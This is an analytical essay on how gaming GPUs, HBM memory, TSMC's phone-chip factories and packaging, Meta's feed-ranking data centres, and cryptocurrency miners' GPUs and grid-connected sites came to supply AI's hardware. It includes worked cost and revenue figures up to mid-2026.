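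The Fury X's package was unusually complicated for a gaming product. AMD (2016) counted 22 pieces of silicon in it: the GPU, four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with five pieces each, and the interposer, a thin slab with very fine wiring beneath the others. Daum attributes the card's disappointing reception to the high cost of HBM. Most gaming cards kept using ordinary graphics memory.

HBM therefore needed buyers other than gamers much sooner than the GPU had. In 2016 Nvidia used second-generation HBM, made by Samsung, in the Tesla P100, a card for scientific computing and AI that cost thousands of dollars. Its buyers could afford expensive memory and cared more about speed than gamers did. The first generation would have suited them poorly because four stacks held only 4 gigabytes.

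Large language models then made HBM indispensable. To produce one token, a chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each, that is about 70 gigabytes per token. The Fury X's memory speed would allow about 7 tokens a second, if the card could hold the model. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which allows about 48. Operators can serve many users with each pass through the weights, but this speed limit still applies to every user, and faster arithmetic would not raise it.

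### What AI paid for

AI companies have paid for the expansion of advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon so that they behave like one chip. They need it partly for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and partly because a lithography machine can print only about 8.6 square centimetres in one exposure. Nvidia's A100 already covered 8.3, so a designer who wants a much larger processor has to join two or more pieces.

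The packaging methods did not come from AI. AMD's gaming card had an interposer in 2015, and TSMC had been selling its own version, CoWoS, for reprogrammable chips since about 2012. By 2019 TSMC also had a cheaper method, InFO, in its fifth generation for phones and other products. Huang put packaging at about 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, a rise from about $7 billion to $12 billion. TSMC's smartphone revenue grew by only 11% over the same year, so most of the increase in packaging revenue must have come from AI and other large chips. Packaging used to take less than a tenth of the company's capital spending. For 2026 TSMC has set aside 10% to 20% for packaging, testing and mask-making together.

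The processes would almost certainly have arrived without AI. TSMC was producing at 7, 5 and 3 nanometres by the end of 2022, when AI's share of its revenue was still small. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, Wei had already said that 2-nanometre production would start in 2025, and it started in the last quarter of that year.

Phone buyers would have needed new processors for cameras, games and battery life even without AI. Synced wrote in 2018 that Apple and Huawei had designed their new chips to run AI programs on phones, so some of the phone demand may have been demand for AI, but probably few people chose a phone for that reason.

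A more serious doubt is how much of the factory construction phones could have supported. In 2019 TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips was NT$524 billion, more than the NT$460 billion it spent on factories and equipment. In 2021 that revenue was NT$695 billion, less than the NT$839 billion it spent. By then TSMC was already counting on PCs and servers to fill much of the new capacity. Without AI, it would probably have developed the same processes at about the same times, but built fewer factories for them and much less packaging capacity.

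AI companies have since moved closer to the front of the queue. TSMC expects strong early demand for its 2-nanometre process from phones and AI, and it describes A16, a related process due in the second half of 2026, as best suited to certain high-performance chips. Before TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $52 billion and $56 billion, Wei spent months asking the cloud companies that buy AI chips whether their demand was real. He said he was "very nervous about it".

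A chip factory stays useful for decades, much longer than the chips it makes. In February 2022 TSMC was still running a factory that opened in 1990, and was making 7-nanometre chips in one from 2012. The company can also convert 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre production, so some equipment bought to make phone chips can later make AI chips on a newer process.

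## Social media, search and cloud companies' data centres

People spend much of their time on their phones scrolling through posts and videos that a program has picked for them. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had too few GPUs to pick them as well as it wanted, so it ordered many more. Two years later it was training the language model Llama 3 on a cluster of 24,576 GPUs. This is a less clear-cut example of another industry building AI's hardware than games or phones, because the program that picks the posts and videos is itself a product of machine learning.

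### An order for Reels, doubled

In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the company's GPU purchase to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta had begun to fill people's feeds with posts from strangers as well as from accounts they followed, which raised the number of posts it could choose from for each person from thousands to hundreds of millions. It lacked the hardware to catch up with TikTok, the rival to its own short-video format, Reels. Zuckerberg says he decided to order enough GPUs for Reels and the feeds, and then to double the order so that Meta would not fall short again. He expected the spare half to go to training large models of some kind, probably also for content.

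Zuckerberg did not say how many chips he ordered. A Reuters report, *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (Cyprus Mail, 2023), put the 2022 orders at billions of dollars, but it relied on a single unnamed source for that figure. If the total was just $2 billion and each chip cost $30,000, a fairly high price for the time, Meta would have received about 67,000 chips. The spare 33,000 would still have filled the cluster that trained Llama 3, so Zuckerberg's story is plausible even on cautious assumptions. Patel mentions 350,000 GPUs in the same interview, but Zuckerberg called that number "the whole fleet". It was Meta's target for the end of 2024, not the size of the order.

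Reuters gave a less flattering account than Zuckerberg's. Until 2022 Meta ran most of its AI work on CPUs, and it had designed its own chip for running trained models. The combination was slower than GPUs, and the chip could handle fewer kinds of model. Executives cancelled the chip's wide release and turned to Nvidia. The order therefore made up for a failed project as well as preparing for unknown needs, and Zuckerberg himself told Patel that he made the decision because Meta was behind.

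Two Meta executives gave similar accounts of using the company's AI chips for recommendations and advertising. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call* (2022), five weeks before ChatGPT was released, Zuckerberg named three priorities: recommendations, advertising and business messaging, and the virtual worlds he calls the metaverse. In February 2023 Susan Li, the finance chief, said that basically all of Meta's AI capacity was going to ads, feeds and Reels.

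### Choosing the next video

A recommendation system predicts what a particular person would do on seeing a particular post. It makes several such predictions, combines them into a score, and puts the posts with the highest scores first. Suppose it counts watching a video to the end as 1 point, sharing it as 20 points, and tapping "not interested" as −30. If the chances of these are 40%, 2% and 1%, the video scores 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. (The weights here are invented.)

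The system stores a list of numbers for every user, post and account in very large tables. To make a prediction, it looks up the relevant lists, adds facts such as the time of day, and runs everything through a neural network. It is trained on records of what people watched, shared and skipped, so users supply the labels for free. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, credits such models with over a trillion dollars of yearly revenue from advertising, search ranking and social media feeds.

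Ordinary servers suited the older versions of these systems because the tables needed a lot of memory, which servers have, and the neural network behind them was small. Recommending posts from strangers required more arithmetic. Scoring 100 million posts once for each of Facebook's roughly 2 billion daily users would have taken 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> scores, hundreds of times the number of model runs, of every kind, that Meta reported for a whole day in 2024. Such systems therefore use a quick calculation to cut the hundreds of millions of posts down to a short list, and a larger model scores only those.

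Larger models also predicted better, which gave Meta a commercial reason to keep enlarging them. Li told investors in October 2022 that one advance in scaling up the recommendation models had increased the time people spent watching Reels on Facebook by 15%. On the next quarter's call (*Earnings Call Transcript*), Zuckerberg said that larger models needed more computation and that Meta had moved them from CPUs to GPUs.

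Meta's data centres were not ready for GPUs, which draw more power than CPUs, give off more heat and have to sit close together on a fast network. According to an internal memo and four people Reuters interviewed, the data centres needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity. Meta paused or cancelled construction at four sites while it changed the design. Advertising revenue paid for this conversion before Meta had made language models a priority.

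### From feeds to Llama

The Reels order probably contributed little to Meta's first two generations of Llama. In an engineering post, Meta (2024) credits its Research SuperCluster, a machine with 16,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Meta built that machine for AI research and first described it in 2022.

Llama 3 fits Zuckerberg's story better. In March 2024 Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, and it was training Llama 3 on one of them. Zuckerberg did not tell Patel whether these chips came from the 2022 order. They could have, since the H100 went on sale in October 2022, but Meta could also have bought them later.

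The two clusters together had 49,152 GPUs, or 14% of the H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of the year. Many of the other H100s were training or running the models behind Reels and the feeds. Zuckerberg said that Meta probably needs more computing to run its models, relative to training them, than most other companies do, because so many people use its apps. Meta later moved some of the ranking work to a cheaper chip of its own, which freed more Nvidia GPUs for training models such as Llama.

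Language models also required many more GPUs to work together on a single job. sysdesign-wiki's *How Meta trains large language models at scale* (2024), a summary of another Meta post, explains that Meta's engineers were used to training many recommendation models at once, each on a modest number of GPUs. Training a large language model is one job that takes up thousands of GPUs, and a single faulty GPU can stall all of them. When Meta first tested its large clusters, they used between 10% and 90% of the network's capacity, while small clusters used over 90%. Engineers reached 90% on the large clusters by changing how they assigned jobs to machines and how data travelled between the machines. They also reduced job start-up times from sometimes hours to minutes.

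### Thousands of cheap machines

Search companies had learned to run very large numbers of computers long before anyone trained a language model on them. Google used thousands of cheap machines, so some were always broken. Its engineers described two solutions that other companies soon copied. The Google File System (2003) kept several copies of every piece of a file on different machines. MapReduce (2004) split a calculation into pieces, sent each piece to a machine that already held the data, and repeated any piece whose machine failed. To count the words on a billion web pages, for example, each machine counted the words on its own pages, and other machines added up the totals for each word.

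Amazon, which ran a large online shop, began renting out storage and computers in 2006. In 2010 it added machines with Nvidia's Tesla GPUs, mainly for scientists and engineers. Researchers could then use a GPU for a few hours without buying one.

AI researchers inside these companies were among the first to benefit. In 2007 Google's translation group used MapReduce to count sequences of up to five words in as much as 2 trillion words of text. Translation software could use these counts to prefer phrases that people actually write. In 2012 Google ran a network with a billion weights on a thousand machines of the same kind. By 2015 it was installing its TPUs in its data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-3, announced in 2020, on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

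The older machines were of limited use for neural networks. MapReduce works well when the pieces of a job can run separately, but the parts of a neural network have to exchange results at every training step. A year after Google's experiment, three machines with gaming cards were enough to train a network of that size. Meta's experience with cooling and networking suggests that data halls full of CPUs needed expensive changes too.

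The companies' experience and software carried over much better. According to Meta (2023), the company began building its first data centre in 2010 and had designed its own GPU servers by 2015. It published its server designs for anyone to use, and Zuckerberg says suppliers then standardised on them, which lowered prices for everyone and saved Meta billions. Meta also gave away PyTorch, its software for building neural networks, and many AI laboratories adopted it.

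### Would Meta keep buying?

Meta's 2022 GPU order passes the test for an adjacent industry fairly well. Meta ordered the GPUs for Reels when it used almost none of its computing for chatbots, and it would have had the same reason to order them if every AI laboratory had closed that summer. But the GPUs had improved partly because of demand from AI. The share of Meta's AI computing used by its most advanced general models has also risen quickly, from almost none at the start of 2023 to about half by mid-2025, according to the outside estimates mentioned earlier.

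Meta would still need to rank posts if research on language models stalled. Li's team judges the spending by whether people watch more and advertisers sell more, and a disappointing chatbot would not change either. A legal cap on very large training runs would probably not affect ranking much either, because Meta trains its ranking models in many smaller jobs.

Even if its ranking work stopped growing, Meta would need new chips as the old ones wore out. If half of a fleet of 350,000 H100s worked on ranking and the chips lasted five years, Meta would need 35,000 replacements a year, more than the number in the cluster that trained Llama 3. These orders would continue to bring chip designers substantial revenue. But the new chips would be used to rank videos, and an AI developer could use them only if Meta diverted them or rented them out. Chips that Meta designs for ranking would be even harder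 to reuse, because it builds them around its own models.

A general fall in AI spending would be more dangerous. On the October 2022 call, Li promised to keep investing if the AI projects brought large gains in revenue and use, and otherwise to slow down. Investors who had lost faith in AI would probably ask harder questions about ranking hardware too, because it is in the same budget and often consists of the same chips. Meta kept expanding its AI capacity in the last two quarters of 2022, even though its advertising revenue in each was 4% lower than a year earlier. But that was a slump in advertising, and Meta still believed the chips would pay for themselves.

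### Who paid

Social media and cloud companies have supplied AI with money as well as machines. Meta (2024) reported that 98% of its 2023 revenue came from advertising. The table shows how its revenue covered its spending. Capital spending covers buildings, servers and other lasting equipment, and only part of it was for AI.

| Meta, in billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 113.6 | 131.9 |
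| Cash from running the business | 50.5 | 71.1 |
| Capital spending | 32.0 | 28.1 |
| Buying back its own shares | 28.0 | 19.8 |
| New long-term borrowing | 9.9 | 8.5 |

In both years, Meta's business produced more than enough cash to pay for all its data centres and chips. Meta borrowed $9.9 billion in 2022, but it spent nearly three times that amount buying back its own shares, so it could have avoided the loan by buying back fewer. In the third quarter of 2022, though, only $173 million was left after capital spending.

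Cloud profits also helped fund AI laboratories. Amazon's cloud business earned about two-thirds of the company's operating profit in 2023, and by early 2024 Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft, which also has a large cloud business, made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in 2019. Neither laboratory could have paid for its computing out of its own sales at the time. Some of the money came back to the investors because the laboratories rented computers from them.

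A company that pays for AI from its own profits can also stop quickly, and Meta's plans for 2023 capital spending show how fast such a budget can change.

| Date | Capital spending for 2023 |
|---|---|
| Plan in October 2022 | $34–39 billion |
| Plan before the February 2023 revision | $34–37 billion |
| Plan in February 2023 | $30–33 billion |
| Actual spending | $28.1 billion |

Actual spending was 23% below the middle of the first range. Meta made the February cut by building fewer data centres, but still planned to expand its AI capacity substantially. It did not need anyone's permission because it was spending its own money on buildings for its own use. The change led it to write off $1.3 billion of data-centre assets in the last quarter of 2022. Cutting chip purchases would have been easier in one respect, because it leaves no half-finished buildings to abandon, though a buyer may lose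 deposits.

The new data centre design also made it cheaper for Meta to cut back later. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Follow Up Call* (2023), Li said that the design could hold both AI and ordinary servers, and that Meta would commit to less capacity at first and add more as needed. Meta had previously built ahead of its expected needs, so if it stopped building under the new approach, there would be fewer finished, empty halls for AI developers to use when they returned.

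## Cryptocurrency mining, GPU clouds and power sites

Cryptocurrency miners built data centres wherever electricity was cheap to earn digital coins, and came to own GPUs and grid connections, which AI developers also need. The old GPUs contributed very little to AI, and CoreWeave, the best-known miner to move into AI, did nearly all of its AI work on new chips. The grid connections have been worth far more. By July 2026, former bitcoin miners had signed contracts worth about $133 billion to house AI computers.

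### How mining works

A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin keeps its record of payments on many independent computers, with no bank in charge. Bitcoin miners add new payments to the record in batches called blocks, and compete for each block by guessing. A machine runs the block and a trial number through a formula that produces a random-looking number, the hash. If the hash falls below a target, the miner wins 3.125 new bitcoins. About every two weeks the network adjusts the target so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however many machines are guessing. Miners therefore share about 450 new bitcoins a day (144 blocks × 3.125), plus fees. Each earns in proportion to its share of the guesses, so an extra machine takes income from the others without raising the total.

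Bitcoin's mining formula is simple enough to build into an ASIC, a chip that does only one task. Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, used a formula that kept looking up data in a big table, so mining speed depended on memory. That suited GPUs, which can read a lot of data from memory at once. In September 2022, a change known as the Merge ended Ethereum mining in a day, so miners could no longer use their GPUs for it. People who deposit coins as security now confirm Ethereum's payments.

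### From Atlantic Crypto to CoreWeave

CoreWeave began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, an Ethereum miner founded by three commodity traders, Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee. According to NBC New York's *Nvidia turned CoreWeave into a major player in AI* (2025), they started with one GPU on a pool table in a Wall Street office, covered the table with GPUs, and then filled a New Jersey garage belonging to Venturo's grandfather. In the podcast *Four CEOs on the Future of AI* (2026), Intrator recalls that they looked at bitcoin first but disliked it because the engineers who designed bitcoin-mining ASICs would probably run them better than they could. GPUs could also do other work if mining stopped paying.

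When cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018, the company bought tens of thousands of GPUs from struggling miners. McBee said in a 2023 podcast interview, *Here Are the Actual Mechanics Behind Powering AI*, that by late 2018 the company was running over 50,000 GPUs and doing more than 1% of the mining on the Ethereum network. He believes it was the largest Ethereum miner in North America. But its rivals could buy the same cards, so it could only beat them by finding cheaper power.

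In 2019 the company changed its name to CoreWeave and began renting out GPUs. It planned to serve film studios, scientists and AI developers, and to mine Ethereum with idle GPUs. McBee says the company saw this arrangement work only briefly, in 2021, before the Merge ended it.

CoreWeave's mining cards brought in an early AI customer. In Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*, Venturo said that an acquaintance who knew the company had a lot of computing capacity asked it to run the AI model behind a friend's text adventure game. Other small companies wanted GPUs but could not afford the large cloud providers' prices, and CoreWeave claimed to charge 80% less.

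### New chips for AI work

The mining cards were mostly gaming cards. Miners want the cheapest card that can do the job, and McBee says they hardly mind if a card is down 2% to 5% of the time. AI customers expect far fewer interruptions, so in 2019 CoreWeave stopped buying gaming cards and bought only data-centre GPUs.

CoreWeave's announcements fit this account. CoreWeave (2021) said it was adding thousands of Nvidia A40s, a data-centre chip, while it was still mining. In 2020 or 2021 it also bought A100s and let EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, use them for free. Intrator says CoreWeave did not yet know how to run GPUs for neural networks, and that the volunteers could hardly complain because access was free. He describes the chips as tuition for learning the business.

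The result was a language model with 20 billion weights, which CoreWeave (2022) announced as the largest that anyone could download at the time. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes training the model on 96 A100 GPUs, each with 40 gigabytes of memory, in twelve servers. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 40 gigabytes, so storing it would have taken at least five mining cards with 8 gigabytes each. Training takes several times as much memory.

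CoreWeave still earned most of its revenue from mining in 2022. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025), citing the company's share prospectus, reports that mining brought in $9.7 million of that year's $15.8 million revenue. After Ethereum mining ended, CoreWeave's revenue rose to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024.

By the end of 2024 CoreWeave had 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres, mostly H100s and closely related chips, according to The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds*. CoreWeave has not published how many mining cards were left. If all 50,000 of its 2018 GPUs had still been running, they would have been 20% of the fleet by number. An H100 does about ten times as many 32-bit calculations a second as Nvidia's GTX 1070, a popular mining card of 2018, so the old cards would have supplied at most about 50,000 / (50,000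 + 200,000 × 10) = 2.4% of the computing power. The H100's lead is larger on the shorter numbers that most AI work uses, and the true share is probably close to zero. CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1* reports that capacity more than quadrupled in 2024, so over three quarters of it was less than a year old.

Mining profits did not pay for the new chips either. CoreWeave spent $8.7 billion on equipment and software in 2024 and raised about $7 billion of debt that year, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025). Lenders accepted the GPUs and contracts from customers such as Microsoft as security.

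The company did carry over practical experience. It had kept GPUs running in buildings so dusty that dirt caked the cards. In *Despite CoreWeave's relentless pursuit of compute, questions remain about AI* (Albergotti, 2025), Venturo compares one site to a chicken coop in North Carolina. The company's staff learned to handle large numbers of failures, and later built a system that finds GPUs likely to fail and removes them before they ruin a training run.

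Goldman (2024), in *An AI company you never heard of just raised $1 billion*, reports that Intrator admitted CoreWeave's founders had no idea what the AI market would become when they were mining. They had bet that GPUs would find other uses. CoreWeave had about 50 employees when ChatGPT came out, two months after the company shut its mining business.

Other miners' cards were no better suited to AI. If CoreWeave's 50,000 GPUs were just over 1% of the Ethereum network in 2018, the whole network had the equivalent of nearly 5 million. One of McBee's interviewers had seen estimates that AI and similar work could reuse 5% to 15% of mining GPUs, or 250,000 to 750,000 cards at the network's 2018 size. McBee doubted that even this was realistic. CoreWeave was selling access to newer chips, so he had a commercial interest in that view, but his reasons about reliability and price are sound. Most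 of the cards probably went to gamers or to miners of smaller currencies.

### What a bitcoin site offers

Bitcoin miners had even less hardware that AI could reuse. A bitcoin-mining ASIC has circuits only for bitcoin's formula, so no software can make it run a neural network. A bitcoin site that switches to AI has to replace its machines, but it keeps the land, the substation, the grid connection and some of the staff.

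Of these, the grid connection is the hardest to replace. A developer who wants 300 megawatts (MW) has to apply to the utility, which works out whether its power lines can carry the load. If they can't, the utility or the developer has to order transformers and build new lines before any computers can run. The process can take years. Miners had gone through it to mine cryptocurrency, when hardly any AI company wanted the sites.

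Bernstein, an investment research firm, argues that miners are really selling a head start on power. It also says they deliver on time because they have experience with construction, labour and electrical equipment. Bernstein recommends the miners' shares, so its praise should carry somewhat less weight. CoreWeave, which has more practical knowledge, tried in July 2025 to buy the bitcoin miner Core Scientific, mainly to get 1.3 gigawatts (GW) of power for future AI data centres. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer that October.

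### Converting a site

High-voltage lines bring electricity to a large mining site, a substation lowers the voltage, and cables carry the power to rows of sheds. Fans in the sheds blow outside air over the machines. An owner who converts the site for AI keeps the lines and the substation but replaces nearly everything after them.

The new power system needs backup. A miner that loses power loses only the coins it would have earned, and many miners switch off on purpose when electricity is expensive, which helps to balance the grid. McBee puts mining halls at tier 0 or 1 on the industry's reliability scale, and AI data centres at tier 3 or 4. Tier 3 usually means that power and cooling are available 99.982% of the time, which allows about 1.6 hours of downtime a year, while a mining card that is off 2% of the time is off for 175 hours a year. To close this gap, the owner has to install batteries,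 generators and a second power path, so that technicians can repair one path while the other carries the load. If the utility granted the connection on condition that the miner would switch off at peak times, the generators may have to cover those hours too.

AI chips are also harder to cool than bitcoin machines. A bitcoin machine uses about 3.5 kilowatts and can tolerate warm, dusty air. A rack of Nvidia's newer AI chips holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, which produces more heat than fans can practically remove. The building therefore needs pipes that carry liquid to the chips, and equipment outside to get rid of the heat.

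A mining site also needs only an ordinary internet connection, because its machines receive a short description of each block and send back an occasional winning guess. AI tenants need high-capacity fibre to customers and to their other data centres, and a dense network inside the building. McBee spoke of supercomputers with 500 miles of fibre. With so much to add, it is often easier to put up a new building beside the substation than to refit a shed.

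CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners’ real prize is power as AI reshapes mining* puts the cost of AI infrastructure at $8 million to $15 million per megawatt, compared with $0.7 million to $1 million for bitcoin mining. Reusing every part of an old mining site would save only 5% to 13% of the cost of building a new one, so most of the advantage must be that the owner can open faster. Cipher Mining signed a lease with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in November 2025 and was due to start handing over space eight months later, in July 2026. A developer without a grid connection might spend that long waiting for the utility's study.

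A delay in opening a data center costs the AI company more than the landlord. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay the miner IREN about $9.7 billion over five years for the use of GPUs that need 200 MW of power, or about $9.7 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, a year's delay at a 100 MW site would cost the AI company nearly $1 billion worth of computing, and the landlord roughly $120 million to $145 million in rent. AI companies can therefore afford to pay well for a site that is ready.

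### Signed, delivered and running

Core Scientific made the first of the large deals in June 2024, when it agreed to provide CoreWeave with 200 MW for 12 years. Expansions in October 2024 and February 2025 raised this to about 590 MW at six sites, with total projected revenue of $10.2 billion. Core Scientific supplies the building, power and cooling, and CoreWeave brings its own GPUs. IREN buys and runs the GPUs as well, so its contract with Microsoft brings in much more per megawatt.

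Bernstein's count in *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026) covers contracts up to 23 July 2026. It values the leases, in which a former miner provides powered space and the tenant brings the computers, at about $133 billion. Deals like IREN's, in which the former miner also supplies the GPUs, bring the total above $150 billion. The table shows the leases. The last column is calculated by dividing the value by the capacity available for computers.

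| Company | Leases signed | Capacity for computers | Value per MW over the whole lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | $36.2 billion | 1,410 MW | $25.7 million |
| TeraWulf | $26.9 billion | 839 MW | $32.1 million |
| Hut 8 | $26.6 billion | 949 MW | $28.0 million |
| Galaxy Digital | $15.0 billion | 526 MW | $28.5 million |
| Cipher Mining | $11.3 billion | 493 MW | $22.9 million |
| Core Scientific | $10.0 billion | 590 MW | $16.9 million |
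| CleanSpark and Riot Platforms | $7.2 billion | | |

The amounts add up to $133 billion, and the top three companies have 67% of it. The last column is only a rough guide to the rent because leases differ in length, but every figure in it is higher than the $8 million to $15 million it costs to build a megawatt.

Little of this capacity exists yet. The contracts cover about 7.5 GW of gross power, which includes cooling and losses. Former miners had delivered only around 600 MW of the capacity for computers, or 12%, which implies a total of about 5 GW. Some of that 600 MW was probably still waiting for chips to arrive or start up, since CoreWeave needs about three months to get new machines earning money. Owners still have to build the rest and connect it to power, a process that runs through 2028.

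The signed figures also depend on a few tenants, and a signed lease is considerably less certain than an occupied building. Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf is worth $19 billion, about 70% of everything TeraWulf has signed, but Anthropic also said in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on its own data centres in Texas and New York. Reuters reported that Microsoft may be able to end its contract with IREN if IREN misses delivery dates.

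CoinShares, a cryptocurrency investment firm, had counted just over $70 billion of AI contracts in early 2026. The total has probably about doubled in half a year, though the two firms may count differently.

### Why miners convert

Mining income depends on the hash price, which is the daily revenue from one petahash (a million billion guesses) per second. CryptoSlate put it at $35.88 on 25 May 2026. A fairly efficient machine uses 20 joules per trillion guesses. One megawatt is a million joules a second, so it can power 1,000,000 / 20 = 50,000 trillion guesses a second, or 50 petahashes. That earns 50 × $35.88 × 365, or about $655,000 a year. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 1,000 × 8,760 × $0.06, or about $526,000, which leaves about $129,000 to pay for staff, repairs and new machines.

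| One megawatt for one year | Revenue | Based on | Who buys the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | $0.65 million | hash price of 25 May 2026 | the miner |
| Cipher's lease to AWS | $1.22 million | $5.5 billion, 300 MW, 15 years | AWS |
| Core Scientific's lease to CoreWeave | $1.44 million | $10.2 billion, 590 MW, 12 years | CoreWeave |
| IREN's GPU service for Microsoft | $9.7 million | $9.7 billion, 200 MW, 5 years | IREN |

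Tenants in such leases usually pay for electricity on top of the rent, so the landlord has nearly all of the $1.2 million to $1.4 million left for other costs. The comparison somewhat overstates hosting's advantage, because a megawatt of computers may need up to 1.5 MW from the grid. But even after adjusting for that, and even if the landlord had to pay for all the electricity, hosting would leave two to three and a half times as much per megawatt of grid power as mining does.

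A landlord still has to pay for the building. At a cost of $8 million per megawatt, Core Scientific's rent would return 18% of the cost each year, before running costs. At $15 million, Cipher's rent would return 8%. CoreWeave was paying about 11% interest on its 2024 loans, and at that rate a $15 million building would incur $1.65 million in interest per megawatt each year, more than either company's rent. Conversion therefore works best for miners who can build cheaply or whose tenants are rich enough to reassure lenders. In January 2026 the investment company Fidelity estimated, according to CryptoSlate, that mining with machines as efficient as the one in the example would match AI hosting at a hash price of $60 to $70. In May the hash price would have had to rise by 67% to 95% to reach that range.

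Miners are also leaving because mining pays badly. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reported in December that the hash price had recently hit a record low and that most listed miners were spending more in total than they earned. In early 2026, the miners CoinShares follows spent an average of about $80,000 in cash to produce one bitcoin. Bitcoin traded near $65,000 on 23 July, 48% below its peak. The May hash price corresponds to a bitcoin price of about $73,000. The fall since then would have cut the $129,000 in the example to less than $60,000 if nothing else had changed.

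The reward for a block will also fall by half in early 2028, to about 1.56 bitcoins. Unless the bitcoin price rises or many competitors quit, a megawatt of mining would then bring in about $327,000 a year, well below what its electricity costs. TeraWulf aims to stop mining by then. Core Scientific's chief executive expects to use all of the company's power for AI and similar customers within three years. IREN is keeping its mining business, but as a shrinking part of the company.

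CoinShares expects listed miners to get as much as 70% of their revenue from AI by the end of 2026, up from about 30% early in the year. Bloomberg Law's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) also described most of them as on course to make more from AI than from mining. At the rents in the table, reaching 70% would take slightly more megawatts of AI than of mining, which seems unlikely with only 600 MW of leases delivered. GPU services make the forecast more plausible. Once IREN's 200 MW for Microsoft is all running, it will bring in as much revenue as nearly 3,000 MW of mining. Miners could therefore get 70% of their revenue from AI while using a much smaller share of their electricity for it.

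On this evidence, bitcoin mining was an adjacent industry until about 2023, and much of it is now becoming a supplier to AI. Almost none of the demand for listed miners' sites came from AI when they built them. The sites they are planning now are mostly for AI tenants, so their funding depends on AI spending.

### Would the sites go back to mining?

Miners have often switched machines off when bitcoin was cheap and on again when it recovered. They cannot do this at a site converted to AI, because a 15-year lease commits the power to the tenant even if mining becomes more profitable, and the old machines are gone. If AI demand fell, many site owners would at first keep collecting rent.

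Whether an owner could go back to mining depends on how far the site's conversion has got. Miners had not yet delivered 88% of the leased capacity in July 2026, and some of those sites were presumably still mining. An owner whose tenant cancelled before construction began could keep the ASICs running and would lose little beyond the expected rent. The owner of a finished AI building may owe $8 million or more per megawatt. At 8% interest, that costs $640,000 per megawatt a year, about five times what mining earned after electricity at May's rate, so the owner would probably fail. A buyer who got the building cheaply from the lenders could fill it with ASICs, but would be paying for cooling and backup power that mining does not need.

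A mass return would also make mining much less profitable for everyone who returned. Mining difficulty in late May corresponds to about 978,000 petahashes per second for the whole network. If 5 GW of AI sites went back to mining with machines like those in the example, they would add 250,000 petahashes per second, or about 26%. If other miners had filled the gap by then and bitcoin stood at its May price, the hash price would fall from $35.88 to $28.57. These machines need $28.80 just to pay for electricity, so they would lose money. The hash price would recover a little as some older machines shut down, but there would be hardly any profit to attract new investment.

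CryptoSlate calculates that the hash price would rise to $44.85 if 20% of the network's computing shut down, and to $51.26 if 30% did. If the calculation is extended, 40% to 49% of that computing would have to shut down before mining matched AI hosting at Fidelity's prices. Other miners would add machines in response to the higher price long before that.

Those miners will probably build in different places. The sites being leased are the ones most useful to AI, with large, steady power connections and room for big buildings. CryptoSlate expects mining to move to cheaper, more intermittent power, often in remote places where AI data centres cannot easily operate. A miner who puts a few hundred machines beside an isolated gas well does not build a substation or grid connection that an AI company could take over.

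Bitcoin would have to be much more expensive for miners to resume building the large sites that AI could use. CryptoSlate estimates that mining would match AI hosting at a bitcoin price between $122,000 and $142,000 if the network stayed the same size. A collapse in AI rents would lower that price, but it would also leave thousands of megawatts of connected sites without tenants, which miners could rent instead of applying for new connections.

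## What the cases have in common, and how 2026 differs

Gamers, phone buyers and bitcoin miners paid for things that AI developers later used, but the terms on which developers got them varied widely between cases. The table compares all six cases on the same four questions.

| Case | AI's share of demand at the time | Who paid | What needed converting | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers, 1980s and 1990s | a small fraction | offices and engineers | programs written for Lisp machines | a few years, because speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months |
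| Gaming GPUs, to 2012 | well under 1% of Nvidia's sales | gamers, with governments funding early research | general programming (CUDA), and networks split to fit the memory | a five-year-old card did a quarter of a new card's work |
| Web text and pictures | almost none | users, advertisers and volunteers | labels for pictures, filters for text, sometimes permission | copies keep, but their contents go out of date |
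| Phone-chip factories, to 2022 | about 6% of TSMC's revenue even in 2023 | phone buyers, later joined by PC buyers | faster versions of each process, and new packaging | decades |
| Data centres for feeds and cloud services, to 2022 | almost none for chatbots, but most of Meta's GPUs if feed ranking counts as AI | advertisers, shoppers and cloud customers | cooling and networks | about five years for chips, longer for buildings |
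| Cryptocurrency sites, to 2023 | almost none | people who bought the coins | nearly everything after the substation | the grid connection stays with the site |

### What recurs

AI developers bought very little of any of these products while others were paying for them. Feed ranking is the only case where this depends on how AI is defined. The Lisp machine, by contrast, depended mostly on AI budgets and disappeared when they shrank.

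The products were also general enough to have a second use, unlike Bitcoin ASICs. A chip that colours pixels can multiply matrices, a foundry makes whatever its customers design, and a substation can feed any kind of computer.

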